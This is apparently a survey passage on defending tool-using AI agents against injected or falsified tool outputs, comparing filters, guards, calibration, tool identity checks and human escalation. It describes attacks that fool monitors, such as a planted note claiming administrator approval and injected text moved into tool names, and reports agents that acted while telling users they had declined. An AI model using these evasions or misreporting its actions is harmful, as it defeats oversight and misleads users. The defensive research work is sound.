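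*StepShield* (2026) does the same calculation for monitors that watch agents for rogue behaviour, which made up 8.1% of its test set. A language-model judge had 95.4% detection and 5.6% false positives, so 60% of its alerts were correct. A pattern-matching monitor had 86% detection and 78% false positives, so 9% of its alerts were correct. Attacks on an ordinary travel assistant are probably much rarer than the 8.1% rate, which the paper calls realistic. At a rate of one in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the judge's alerts would be correct.

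A filter can still be useful when such a low share of its rejections are malicious. In the example with 1,094 rejections, the user loses about ten good replies for every malicious one stopped. That tradeoff could be reasonable for protecting a bank account, but not for avoiding a slightly wrong estimate of a hotel bill.

### When rejection is worth its cost

Let R be the cost of a false rejection, M the cost of a false acceptance, and p the probability that a particular reply is harmful, given what the agent knows about it. Accepting the reply has an average cost of pM, and rejecting it has an average cost of (1 − p)R. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

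p > R / (R + M).

If using a harmful reply is 99 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the agent should reject any reply with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. The cutoff rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. Yan and colleagues made a similar judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is when they chose the weights in GuardedJoint.

The cutoff also determines where to set k, the limit on the likelihood ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma:

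k = (R / M) × P(harmless) / P(harmful).

If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and M = 99R, k is about 10. In the invented example of four kinds of reply, a rate accompanied by a request to the assistant had a ratio of 8.5, which is below k, so the agent should accept it. If M were 200R, k would be about 5 and the agent should reject it.

The developer has to convert an OOD score into a probability of harm before using this cutoff. The conversion requires labelled examples of harmful and harmless replies, or at least an estimate of how often unfamiliar replies are harmful.

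#### Chow's rule and the option to ask

Many systems can also decline to decide. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, traces the study of this option to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Chow's classifier "rejects" an input by leaving it undecided, at a fixed penalty, when its most probable answer is still too uncertain. The travel assistant would do the equivalent by asking the user instead of refusing the reply.

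Let p be the probability that a reply is bad, M the loss from accepting a bad reply, and R the loss from rejecting a good one. If asking the user carries a loss of A and the user always answers correctly, asking is best when p is between A/M and 1 − A/R. With R = 10, M = 90 and A = 1, the assistant should accept the reply when p is below 1.1%, reject it when p is above 90%, and ask in between. If it couldn't ask, it should reject replies when p is above 10%. Chow's original rule is the case where M = R.

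The range of p in which asking the user is best is wide only if users pay attention. If they caught only 13.6% of harmful replies, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, and never refused a harmless one, asking would be best only when p was between about 8% and 10%. A developer who plans to send every doubtful reply to the user should therefore measure how accurately users judge them.

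### Measured trade-offs in agents

Many injection benchmarks contain no helpful instructions from external sources, so a defence can ignore all external instructions without hurting task performance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that require the agent to follow a helpful external instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. It combines these tasks with planted attacks to make 560 test cases. The table shows results for agents based on GPT-4o.

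| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | marks tool outputs with special delimiters | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | discards outputs that a detector flags | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | discards outputs that a detector flags | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
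| ProtectAI | discards outputs that a detector flags | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT | makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | fixes the plan in code before reading outside data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI stopped nearly all attacks, mainly by preventing the agent from doing anything useful. PIGuard's result is consistent with Liu's finding that the detector flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs by default. At that rate, about 91% of tasks with seven tool outputs would have at least one false positive, and AgentDyn's tasks average 7.1 steps.

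Prompt Guard 2 did no visible harm when there was no attack, but task completion fell to 20.8% under attack. Even a correct detection can prevent the agent from completing its task because, as Li and colleagues explain, Prompt Guard 2 discards the whole output when it detects an injection, including information that the task needs.

The test probably exaggerates some of these losses. The researchers told the agents to complete every task without asking for confirmation, so the agents could not recover by asking. They also focused on older models, because newer ones had probably been trained on the attack used in the test. Each task counts for 1.7 points, so small differences between defences mean little.

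#### StepGuard

Zheng and colleagues got a better balance by checking the agent's proposed actions instead of filtering what it reads. To train the guard that does this, they built pairs of examples that share the same history and differ only in the next action, which is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Other examples use similar tools for harmless purposes, so that the guard does not learn to reject actions because of a tool's name.

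| Test | Attack success or harm score, without and with StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1%, 1.2% | 89.7%, 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2%, 9.3% | 73.3%, 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8, 3.4 | 70.9%, 52.8% |

The paper's main result is that the guard cut attack success by 77.3% (from 23.2% to 5.3%) and utility by 2.8 points, averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The loss of utility comes entirely from AgentDyn, where completion fell by 6.6 points. The average leaves out AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests as well as benign tasks, and where completion fell by 18.1 points. The loss thus depends heavily on the agent's work, and AgentDyn is the closest of these tests to an assistant that follows instructions from new sources.

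Training can also improve the trade-off. After its first round of training, the guard correctly classified 91.1% of unsafe actions but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then gave more weight to whichever group the guard was classifying less accurately. This adjustment raised completion on AgentDyn from 60.0% to 66.7%, compared with the same training without it, while attack success rose only from 9.0% to 9.3%.

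General language models used as guards can strike very different balances between missed attacks and false rejections. In *SkillHarm* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% of successful attacks of one type but blocked 42% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 36% and blocked 26%. If one run in 1,000 contained such an attack, Terra would be the better choice only if a false acceptance did at least 500 times as much harm as a false rejection.

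### Error rates in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks, is a rare case of a widely used agent with published error rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans tool outputs before the agent reads them. If an output looks like an attack, the probe adds a warning and passes the output on, so the agent loses no information to a false positive.

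A separate classifier decides whether the agent may carry out an action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs, so text planted in those outputs cannot reach it directly. A quick check is biased towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews only the actions that the quick check flags.

| Version | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data-theft attempts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
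|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Overeager actions go beyond what the user authorised. The sample has only 52 of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

If mistakes were independent, the quick check alone would interrupt 99% of sessions with 50 harmless calls, and both checks together would interrupt 18%. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of the blocks would be correct. Anthropic limits the disruption by giving the agent the reason for each block and having it look for a safer route, so a false positive usually leads to a single retry. The system escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This design lowers R in the cost rule, which justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm.

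The classifier's miss rate varies greatly with the test. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. After Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes in that test were made through file edits, which auto mode allows without running the classifier.

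In another test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result. Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives separate error rates for the probe, the component most like a filter on tool outputs.

### Conformal calibration

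A developer who cannot estimate the probability of harm can still limit false alarms. Conformal calibration does this by ranking a new reply's score among the scores of n reference replies that the developer did not use to fit the score. The reply's p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

This p measures rank, not the probability of harm in the cost rule. The agent rejects the reply if p is at or below a chosen limit, such as 1%. With 999 reference replies and that limit, the agent rejects a new reply if four of them score at least as high (p = 0.005) and accepts it if 30 do (p = 0.031).

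When the new reply comes from the same source as the references, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 ranks, ignoring ties. The p-value is therefore 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. This limit holds for any score. A score that ignored the text and returned random numbers would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of attacks.

With 50 references, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a 1% limit rejects nothing, however strange the reply. The developer needs at least 99 references to use a 1% limit.

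Even with 99 references, the 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the reference sets the developer might have drawn. If the agent rejects any reply that scores above all 99, there is a 13.5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is more than 2%. With 999 references, the chance is about 0.5%. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, p-values from one reference set are dependent, so an unlucky set affects every later call. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops guarantees that hold with high probability for the set in use, though using them sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

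#### Too few examples of harm

A developer can also use the method to limit missed attacks, but this requires known attacks. To miss no more than 5% on average, the developer sorts the scores of n known attacks from lowest to highest and uses the score at position 0.05(n + 1), rounded down, as the threshold. The agent blocks everything that scores at or above it. With fewer than 19 attacks, the position rounds down to zero, and the method blocks everything.

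Ray tested 23 language models and dedicated guards as judges. Each round used about half of the 35 attack goals for calibration. With a 5% limit on missed attacks, every judge blocked everything. With a 10% limit, the threshold was the lowest score among the calibration attacks, and Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

Long tasks need still more examples. The simplest way to keep the chance of missing any attack below 5% over 20 steps is to allow a 0.25% chance at each step, which requires at least 399 known attacks. Ray shows that calibrating on whole runs removes the need to divide the 5% by 20, but those runs must then resemble future runs as a whole.

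#### Why the guarantee does not reach a new source

These guarantees assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Replies from an unconfigured source are not exchangeable with those from the configured converter. If the second converter's field names push all its replies' scores above the 999 reference scores, each reply has p = 0.001 and the agent rejects them all. The second converter's false-rejection rate is then 100%, even though the false-alarm rate for the configured converter is still 1%.

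The developer could possibly remedy this by calibrating on tools instead of replies, using one reply from each of 99 harmless tools that played no part in fitting the score. If the next harmless tool resembled a random draw from the same population, the chance of falsely rejecting its first reply would be at most 1%. But the filter would have to accept replies as varied as those from the 99 tools, so it would probably catch fewer attacks.

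Attackers also break the assumption. Ray added a short note to the text that 11 judges saw, claiming that an administrator had already given approval. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges, including from 23% to 80% for Gemma-2-9B. An attack that raises the miss rate by η per step can raise the guaranteed limit by as much as Hη over H steps, so a 5% limit over 20 steps can become 25% if η is one percentage point.

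A change of language alone can shift a guard's error rates. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that when requests were translated, every significant change in guard models with at least 12 billion parameters was an increase in false positives. Significant losses in detection occurred only in models with fewer than 10 billion. A guard whose threshold was chosen on English requests may therefore refuse too much or too little when the travel assistant's user writes in Georgian.

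### How blocking changes what the agent does next

Developers often choose a threshold by running an agent without a filter, scoring the recorded steps, and counting how many each threshold would have blocked. These recordings do not show how the agent would react to being blocked. After losing the second converter's reply, for example, the assistant might tell the user that it has no rate, or search the registry for a third converter.

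Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically as long as nothing blocks them. After a block, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. Their recordings and scores are the same, but the second needs more blocking to stay safe, so no method that uses only those recordings can work out the real trade-off for both.

To measure the effect, Ray ran an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B through 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted attacks. A judge scored each tool call before it ran, and a gate dropped calls that scored above a threshold.

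| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The gate with the smaller (3B) judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. In a separate test with pairs of identical actions, one requested by the user and the other requested in a tool output, the 3B judge barely distinguished the two. It gave the unauthorised action the higher score 56% of the time, with ties counting half, compared with 97% for the 7B judge.

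The share of blocked calls poorly predicted the drop in task completion. The 3B gate blocked 91% of calls on banking tasks, yet completion only fell from 38.2% to 37.5%. It blocked a smaller share on office tasks, 85%, but completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. No attack on the office tasks had succeeded even without a gate, so the gate added no measured protection there.

The gates also seem to have caused some attacks to succeed. In a rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray explains that blocking one action can lead the agent to take another that exposes it to a different attack. Some of these cases may be due to random variation, since the number of successful attacks without a gate also fell from 45 to 38 between runs. The agent and judges were small, old models, so a current model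 might recover better from a block.

The cost rule needs one more term when blocking affects later steps. Let G be the expected later cost after blocking minus the expected later cost after allowing. From a formula that Ray derives, the agent should block when

p ≥ (R + G) / (R + M).

If G is zero, the cutoff is again R/(R + M), which is 10% when R = 10 and M = 90. If a blocked assistant tends to try riskier converters, and this adds an expected loss of 5 (G = 5), the cutoff rises to 15%. Estimating G requires running the agent with the filter in place.

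A gate can also block fewer harmless proposals if it keeps a record of what it has already blocked. Ray calculated this for an invented two-step task in which blocking the first proposal leads to a second. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high and 2% if the first scored low. With the chance of a violation limited to 5%, the best gate with a record blocked 0.55 harmless proposals per task on average. The best gate that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and the best fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

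## Checking a doubtful source by identity, behaviour or a human answer

When an agent cannot tell from the text of a reply whether the reply is true, it needs other information. It can check who runs the tool, send the tool questions with known answers, look for a second source or ask the user. Most of these checks are difficult to apply to the second converter, because nobody connected with the assistant has used it before.

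### Allowlists, signatures and pinned definitions

An allowlist names the tools an agent may use. A digital signature lets the agent's client check that the holder of a particular key produced a file or message and that nobody has altered it since. A developer pins a tool's definition by computing a hash (a short fingerprint) of its name, description and schema when approving the tool. The client recomputes the hash at each connection and refuses the tool if the hash has changed. A developer can also pin a version, so the client always installs the same release.

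| Check | What it confirms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Someone approved this tool | Later changes to the tool |
| Signature | The key's holder produced this content | Whether the key's holder is honest or correct |
| Pinned definition | The name, description and schema are the same as before | Changes to the code behind them |
| Pinned version | The package is the same release | Changes to the services and libraries it relies on |

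These checks take little compute, and an approved tool passes them even if its output looks odd. But an allowlist refuses every good tool that nobody has approved yet, including the second converter if it is trustworthy. The other three checks confirm that something has stayed the same, which helps little if it was bad from the start.

Chen and colleagues point out that pinning also misses a rug pull that changes a tool's behaviour but not its definition. They found changes in 7 of 59 published tools despite fixed versions. Three were weather tools that returned new content. A fourth, which recommends documentation pages, drifted until its responses no longer resembled the recorded ones. The other three changed the form of their error messages after a reinstall, because a library they depend on had been updated. None of the changes looked malicious, but a malicious one could have got past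 the pins in the same way.

### Recognising a tool by its answers

ProbeID, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, identifies a tool by how it responds:

1. When a developer admits a tool, ProbeID generates test queries from its schema and records the trusted tool's responses.
2. It removes fields that normally change, such as timestamps, and puts the rest in a standard order.
3. When the agent later needs the tool, ProbeID secretly draws some of the stored queries and sends them to every candidate.
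4. For each candidate, it averages the distance between the new responses and the recorded ones, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.
5. It picks the candidate with the smallest average, but abstains if even that average is too large or if the two best candidates are too close to call. If there is only one candidate, ProbeID just checks whether its average is small enough.

As a simplified example, suppose a converter's response has four fields and the distance is the share of fields that differ. An impostor that always falsifies the result and copies the other three fields has an average distance of 0.25. If it falsifies only one result in ten, the average is 0.025.

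#### The number of probes

Let the margin γ be the gap between the genuine tool's expected distance and that of the closest impostor. If every measured average is within γ/2 of its expected value, the genuine tool comes first. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, one candidate's average misses that range with probability at most 2 exp(−mγ²/2) after m probes. Adding this up over N candidates and requiring a total of at most δ gives

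m > (2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ).

With a margin of 0.5, nine candidates and a 5% chance of error, the right side is 8 × ln 360, or 47.1, so ProbeID needs 48 probes. It has to send them to all nine candidates, for a total of 432 calls. Subtler impostors, which have a smaller margin, increase the number of probes per candidate more than extra candidates do. Halving the margin to 0.25 raises that number to 189, while increasing the candidates to ninety at the original margin raises it only to 66.

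The bound of 48 probes applies to a rule that always picks the nearest candidate. If ProbeID is allowed to abstain, it needs four times as many probes to guarantee a decision. The bound also assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that responses to different probes are independent.

#### Results with impostors and altered tools

In the main test, each genuine tool had eight impostors with the same description. When forced to choose using at most 12 stored queries, ProbeID picked the genuine tool 95.6% of the time, while programs that choose by description were right about as often as chance (11%). Checking whether responses were identical did equally well. The test left out genuine tools whose impostors were all indistinguishable from them. When the researchers set the abstention thresholds to guarantee a low error rate, ProbeID made no mistakes but decided only 15% of the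 cases.

Chen and colleagues then ran an agent on the 16 tasks in which some tools had undergone a rug pull. ProbeID cut the number of tainted tasks from 15 to 9. It refused 102 calls, and the number of altered calls that got through fell from 93 of 1,476 to 20 of 1,159. It refused no calls when none of the tools had undergone a rug pull.

The remaining altered responses came from two tools that passed every check. One works on data the agent created earlier in the task, but the stored queries referred to data that did not exist. The other accepts only seven different test queries, and its responses to all seven were unchanged. Both tools had a distance of exactly zero, so sending more of the stored queries would not have exposed the alterations.

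Keeping the stored queries secret also matters, because an operator who knows them can answer them honestly and cheat on the rest. Without that knowledge, an operator who answers 95% of queries honestly has a 91% chance of giving at least one false answer to 48 random probes. The agent test gave up some of this secrecy by sending each tool's whole set of queries at every check.

Currency converters are hard to check against recorded answers because exchange rates change. The developer could ask for rates on past dates, but a converter could return those correctly and falsify only the current rate. Like an OOD score, ProbeID uses only the responses, so it would not detect anything else the converter's code does.

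The larger problem is that an unconfigured source has no trusted responses on record, so ProbeID has nothing to compare the second converter's answers with. ProbeID can establish whether a tool still behaves like the one a developer approved, but the developer must decide by other means whether to approve it. If the converter were already dishonest when its responses were recorded, ProbeID would treat the dishonest behaviour as the approved behaviour.

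### Testing a server before and during use

MCPShield, from Zhou and colleagues, needs no trusted reference, because it compares a tool's behaviour with the tool's own description. Before the first real call, a language model writes mock calls with invented arguments, so that no user data reaches the server. For the converter, these might include an ordinary sum in lari and a currency code that does not exist. The model then judges whether each response is malicious or inconsistent with the description. MCPShield calculates

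denial score = mock calls judged bad / all mock calls

over all the server's tools, and rejects the server if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the model reviews the results together and makes a final decision.

During real calls, MCPShield runs the server's code inside a guard that logs what the code does and lets it access only specified files and network addresses. At regular intervals, the model also compares recent calls with earlier ones to look for gradual changes.

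With MCPShield, agents withstood an average of 95% of attacks from the 76 malicious servers, compared with 10% without it. Each stage caught some rug pulls that the others missed. The mock calls caught 2% to 55% of them, depending on the language model, the guard 35% to 58%, and the later review 1% to 27%. A server that behaves well at first will pass many early tests, and a review of past calls may come after the damage is done.

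Zhou and colleagues describe MCPShield as avoiding false positives, but their results support this for only some of the models:

| Language model | Harmless servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.5% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.4% |

These rates are averages over five runs. The percentages for single runs are mostly consistent with a sample of 17 servers, so the rates are rough. Still, an agent using Qwen3-235B would probably reject many good new tools.

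MCPShield works best when the agent runs the server's code on its own machine. If the second converter runs on its operator's computer, the guard cannot observe or restrict what the code does there. The mock calls also carry a flag that marks them as mock. If the server can read this flag, a hostile operator could program it to behave well only when the flag is present, much like the tools in TRUST-BENCH that turn harmful after exploration. A mock call will also expose a false exchange rate only if the judging model can roughly estimate the correct rate.

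### Grading tools by origin and behaviour

Web pages pose a similar problem when they offer tools of their own. WebMCP is a draft standard that lets a page register tools for a visiting agent. A guesthouse's booking page might offer a tool for checking dates, but an advertising script on the same page can register tools too, and browsers treat both scripts as having the same origin. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, propose that the browser give each tool one of three grades:

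- Green tools have a valid credential from the browser and behave as declared.
- Yellow tools have a valid credential but declare that they change something on the page.
- Red tools lack a valid credential or have broken their declaration, for example by sending data over the network after declaring themselves read-only.

The grade determines how the agent handles a tool's text. The design uses a privileged model that can call tools and a quarantined model that cannot. The quarantined model reads suspicious descriptions and outputs first and looks for planted instructions. For red tools, the browser is also meant to ask the user, but the researchers did not test this step.

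They planted attacks in tool descriptions or in returned content and ran each kind 80 times. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Attack in description | Attack in returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Grades alone | 71 | 38 |
| Grades, with text removed by fixed rules | 25 | 2 |
| Grades, with a quarantined model reading the text | 0 | 2 |

Grades alone made almost no difference. Any script that registers a tool gets a valid credential, so the attackers' tools had valid ones. The browser also assigns the grade at registration, before the tool has returned anything. The credentials did stop all attempts by one script to replace or remove another script's tools.

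The quarantined model did much better, but an attacker who knew its instructions got 15 of 16 planted descriptions past it. The attacker moved the harmful suggestion into the tool's name, which led the privileged model to call the tool before the inspection finished. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend delaying all calls until the inspection is done.

If an agent drops a source partway through a task, as when the travel assistant rejects the second converter, it should also discard the replies it has already accepted from that source. In 20 runs, a tool on one page planted an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the tool's earlier output was still in the agent's context. Invalidating that output as well reduced the rate to zero.

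### Comparing independent sources

The quarantined model looks for planted instructions, so it would probably pass a false exchange rate with no instructions attached. The assistant could catch the false rate by checking another source, but only if the two sources are independent. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts the independent sources for a fact as the smallest number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for it. Two converters that copy their rates from the same bank count as one source, because corrupting the bank's data changes both.

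Suppose at most one source is corrupt and honest sources always report the correct value. If two independent converters both price the room at 200 dollars, at least one of them is honest, so the price is right. If one reports 200 and the other 150, the assistant knows something is wrong but not which price to use. If a third source also reports 200, that price is right, because 150 could be correct only if two sources were corrupt. Recovering the correct value despite k corrupt sources requires more than 2k independent sources in total. Real converters also update at slightly different times, so the assistant would need to allow for small differences.

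Pandey and colleagues tested this approach with five current language models. A realistic injection misled four of them, and without protection most attacks led to a fraudulent action. Their program, which reads each source separately and applies these rules, allowed no fraudulent actions. However, it depends on reading the sources correctly. If the same language model misreads all three converters in the same way, their agreement doesn't show that the result is right.

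Independent confirmation can also be hard to find. In a database of 70,966 sanctioned people, companies and other entities, about 15% had entries from three or more independent authorities, and roughly three-quarters had just one. None of 450 software packages had three independent sources for its origin. Exchange rates are easier to confirm because many institutions publish them.

Some facts have only one natural source. The guesthouse decides which bank account should receive the deposit, so no other sources can outvote a fraudster's e-mail that gives a different account number. Pandey and colleagues prove that a single-source value is safe to use only with a trusted anchor, a record that the attacker cannot alter. For payments, they require the account to match the payee's name at the bank and to appear on a list of previously approved accounts.

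### Limiting what doubtful data can influence

An agent can also use a doubtful reply for some purposes but not others. CaMeL, the best-known defence of this kind, fixes an agent's plan before reading outside data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one language model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, without access to tools, reads outside text and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks this record against the developer's policies.

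Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the guesthouse's deposit if the room costs less than 220 dollars. If the converter's reply includes an instruction to forward the user's bookings, the assistant doesn't forward them, because the plan has no such step and the model that wrote the plan never receives the reply. If an e-mail supplies a new account number, the interpreter records that the number came from an e-mail, and a policy can block the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a general version of this protection, in which changing untrusted data cannot change any trusted value.

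An agent that never let less trusted data influence a protected decision could do very little, since it needs outside data to make decisions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual exception, called endorsement, in which a policy allows such data to influence the decision. The developer then has to decide which data to endorse, and could make endorsement conditional on a second source or a trusted anchor.

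Tracking a value's origin does not show whether the value is correct. If the room costs 250 dollars but the converter reports 200, the program will follow its plan exactly and pay the deposit because of the false rate. The developer could reduce the risk by having the program show the user the price and its source before paying.

How much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. On AgentDojo, it stopped nearly all prompt injections while keeping task performance comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction on that benchmark as modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But CaMeL completed none of the tasks on AgentDyn, probably because an agent with a fixed plan cannot follow the outside instructions that those tasks depend on.

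### What agents do when tool outputs conflict

If two converters disagree and the assistant has no third source, it should tell the user about the conflict instead of picking one of the rates. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop in such situations. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes it right to complete the first and wrong to complete the second. An agent passes only if it completes the first and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

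The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models succeeded at completing tasks 80.6% of the time and at stopping 59.1% of the time. Newer models may do better, but greater skill at tasks may not be enough, because within each model, success at completing one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success at stopping on the other.

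Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. The models passed an average of 28% of these pairs, and the best result was 40%. In one task, the user asked for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document. The file's metadata gave the year as 2024, but the official registry gave 2025. The right response was to report the discrepancy, but some models wrote the briefing anyway.

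In the categories where the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the agents' failures to stop happened after a tool result had revealed it. A developer should therefore not rely on the model to act on a conflict. An ordinary program outside the model can compare the two exchange rates and hold the payment if they conflict, whatever the model decides.

The comparison of rates also has to happen before the assistant pays a deposit or cancels another booking. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and stopping at that point would not have restored the flight. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have stopped, they took the action and also told the user that they had declined.

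### When an agent should ask for help

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that asking for help should be a standard part of how agents work. Training cannot cover every situation, and the training data cannot resolve the ambiguity in some new ones. A robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter cannot tell whether it may break a vase that stands in the way. Plaut proposes that agents learn to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations and then ask a supervisor or do something safe. An agent would thus use an OOD score to decide when to ask for help rather than what to reject.

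#### A simple rule against OOD detectors

Tests in the video game CoinRun show how hard it can be to choose the right moment. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers then move the coin, the agent runs past it to the far wall, although it had seemed to learn to collect the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

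Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the agent ask a second agent, trained on the moved coins, what to do next. To decide when to ask, they tried several measures of uncertainty and an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. All of these worked better than never asking, but asking at random, with the same small probability at every step, did about as well as the best version of the detector and better than the uncertainty measures. With those measures, the agent mostly asked for help after reaching the far wall, when it had already missed the coin. Its internal representation of the game apparently did not include the coin.

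In a follow-up experiment that Plaut describes, once the first agent asked for help, the second took over for the rest of the level. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, like the random rule in the earlier study. More sophisticated OOD methods, including Deep SVDD, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

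The fixed-probability rule works as a rough timer. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, an agent has a 39% chance of asking within 50 steps and an 87% chance within 200, so it usually asks when a level is taking unusually long. Plaut notes that the rule works in CoinRun only because running to the wrong place does no harm. The travel assistant, by contrast, might pay a deposit at a false exchange rate within a few steps, long before a timer would prompt it to ask. The experiments also used small game-playing networks, so they give only indirect evidence about language-model agents. They still suggest that a developer should compare any OOD score with simple rules before relying on it.

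#### The conditions of the guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent can be almost as safe as its mentor if it can ask for help. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates the right action. If μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, the probability of avoiding it over all T steps is the product μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T. With a probability of 99.9% at each step, the probability of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps is only 37%.

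The researchers measure regret, here the mentor's product minus the agent's. They give an algorithm for which both the regret and the share of steps spent asking approach zero as T grows. The result depends on several conditions:

- What the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Formally, using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖, for some constant L.
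- The mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version of this condition requires a finite VC dimension and inputs that do not concentrate on a few points.
- The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks.

Similarity alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without assuming the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class, any algorithm that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this work with a method that uses an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

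Tool outputs fit the first condition poorly. "100 EUR = 115.00 USD" and "100 EUR = 151.00 USD" are almost identical as text, but the assistant should accept one and reject the other. Plaut also acknowledges that the theory assumes similarity can be measured perfectly, which real OOD scores do not do.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if users approve most of the dangerous commands they see, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, an agent that matches them will not be safe. The assistant can make the user's job easier by asking about something the user is likely to know, such as whether they agreed by telephone to pay a deposit, rather than the exchange rate for the lari.

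#### Stopping when nobody can answer

If nobody is available to help, an agent can abandon the task. Plaut reports an experiment with 12 language models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks, which tested two versions of an added prompt that allowed the agent to quit. The more detailed version required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. On a scale from 0 to 3, this version raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by 0.03. The shorter version, which only mentioned the option to quit, raised safety by 0.17. The experiment had no prompt that urged caution without offering the option to quit, so some of the gain may have come from reminding the models to be careful.
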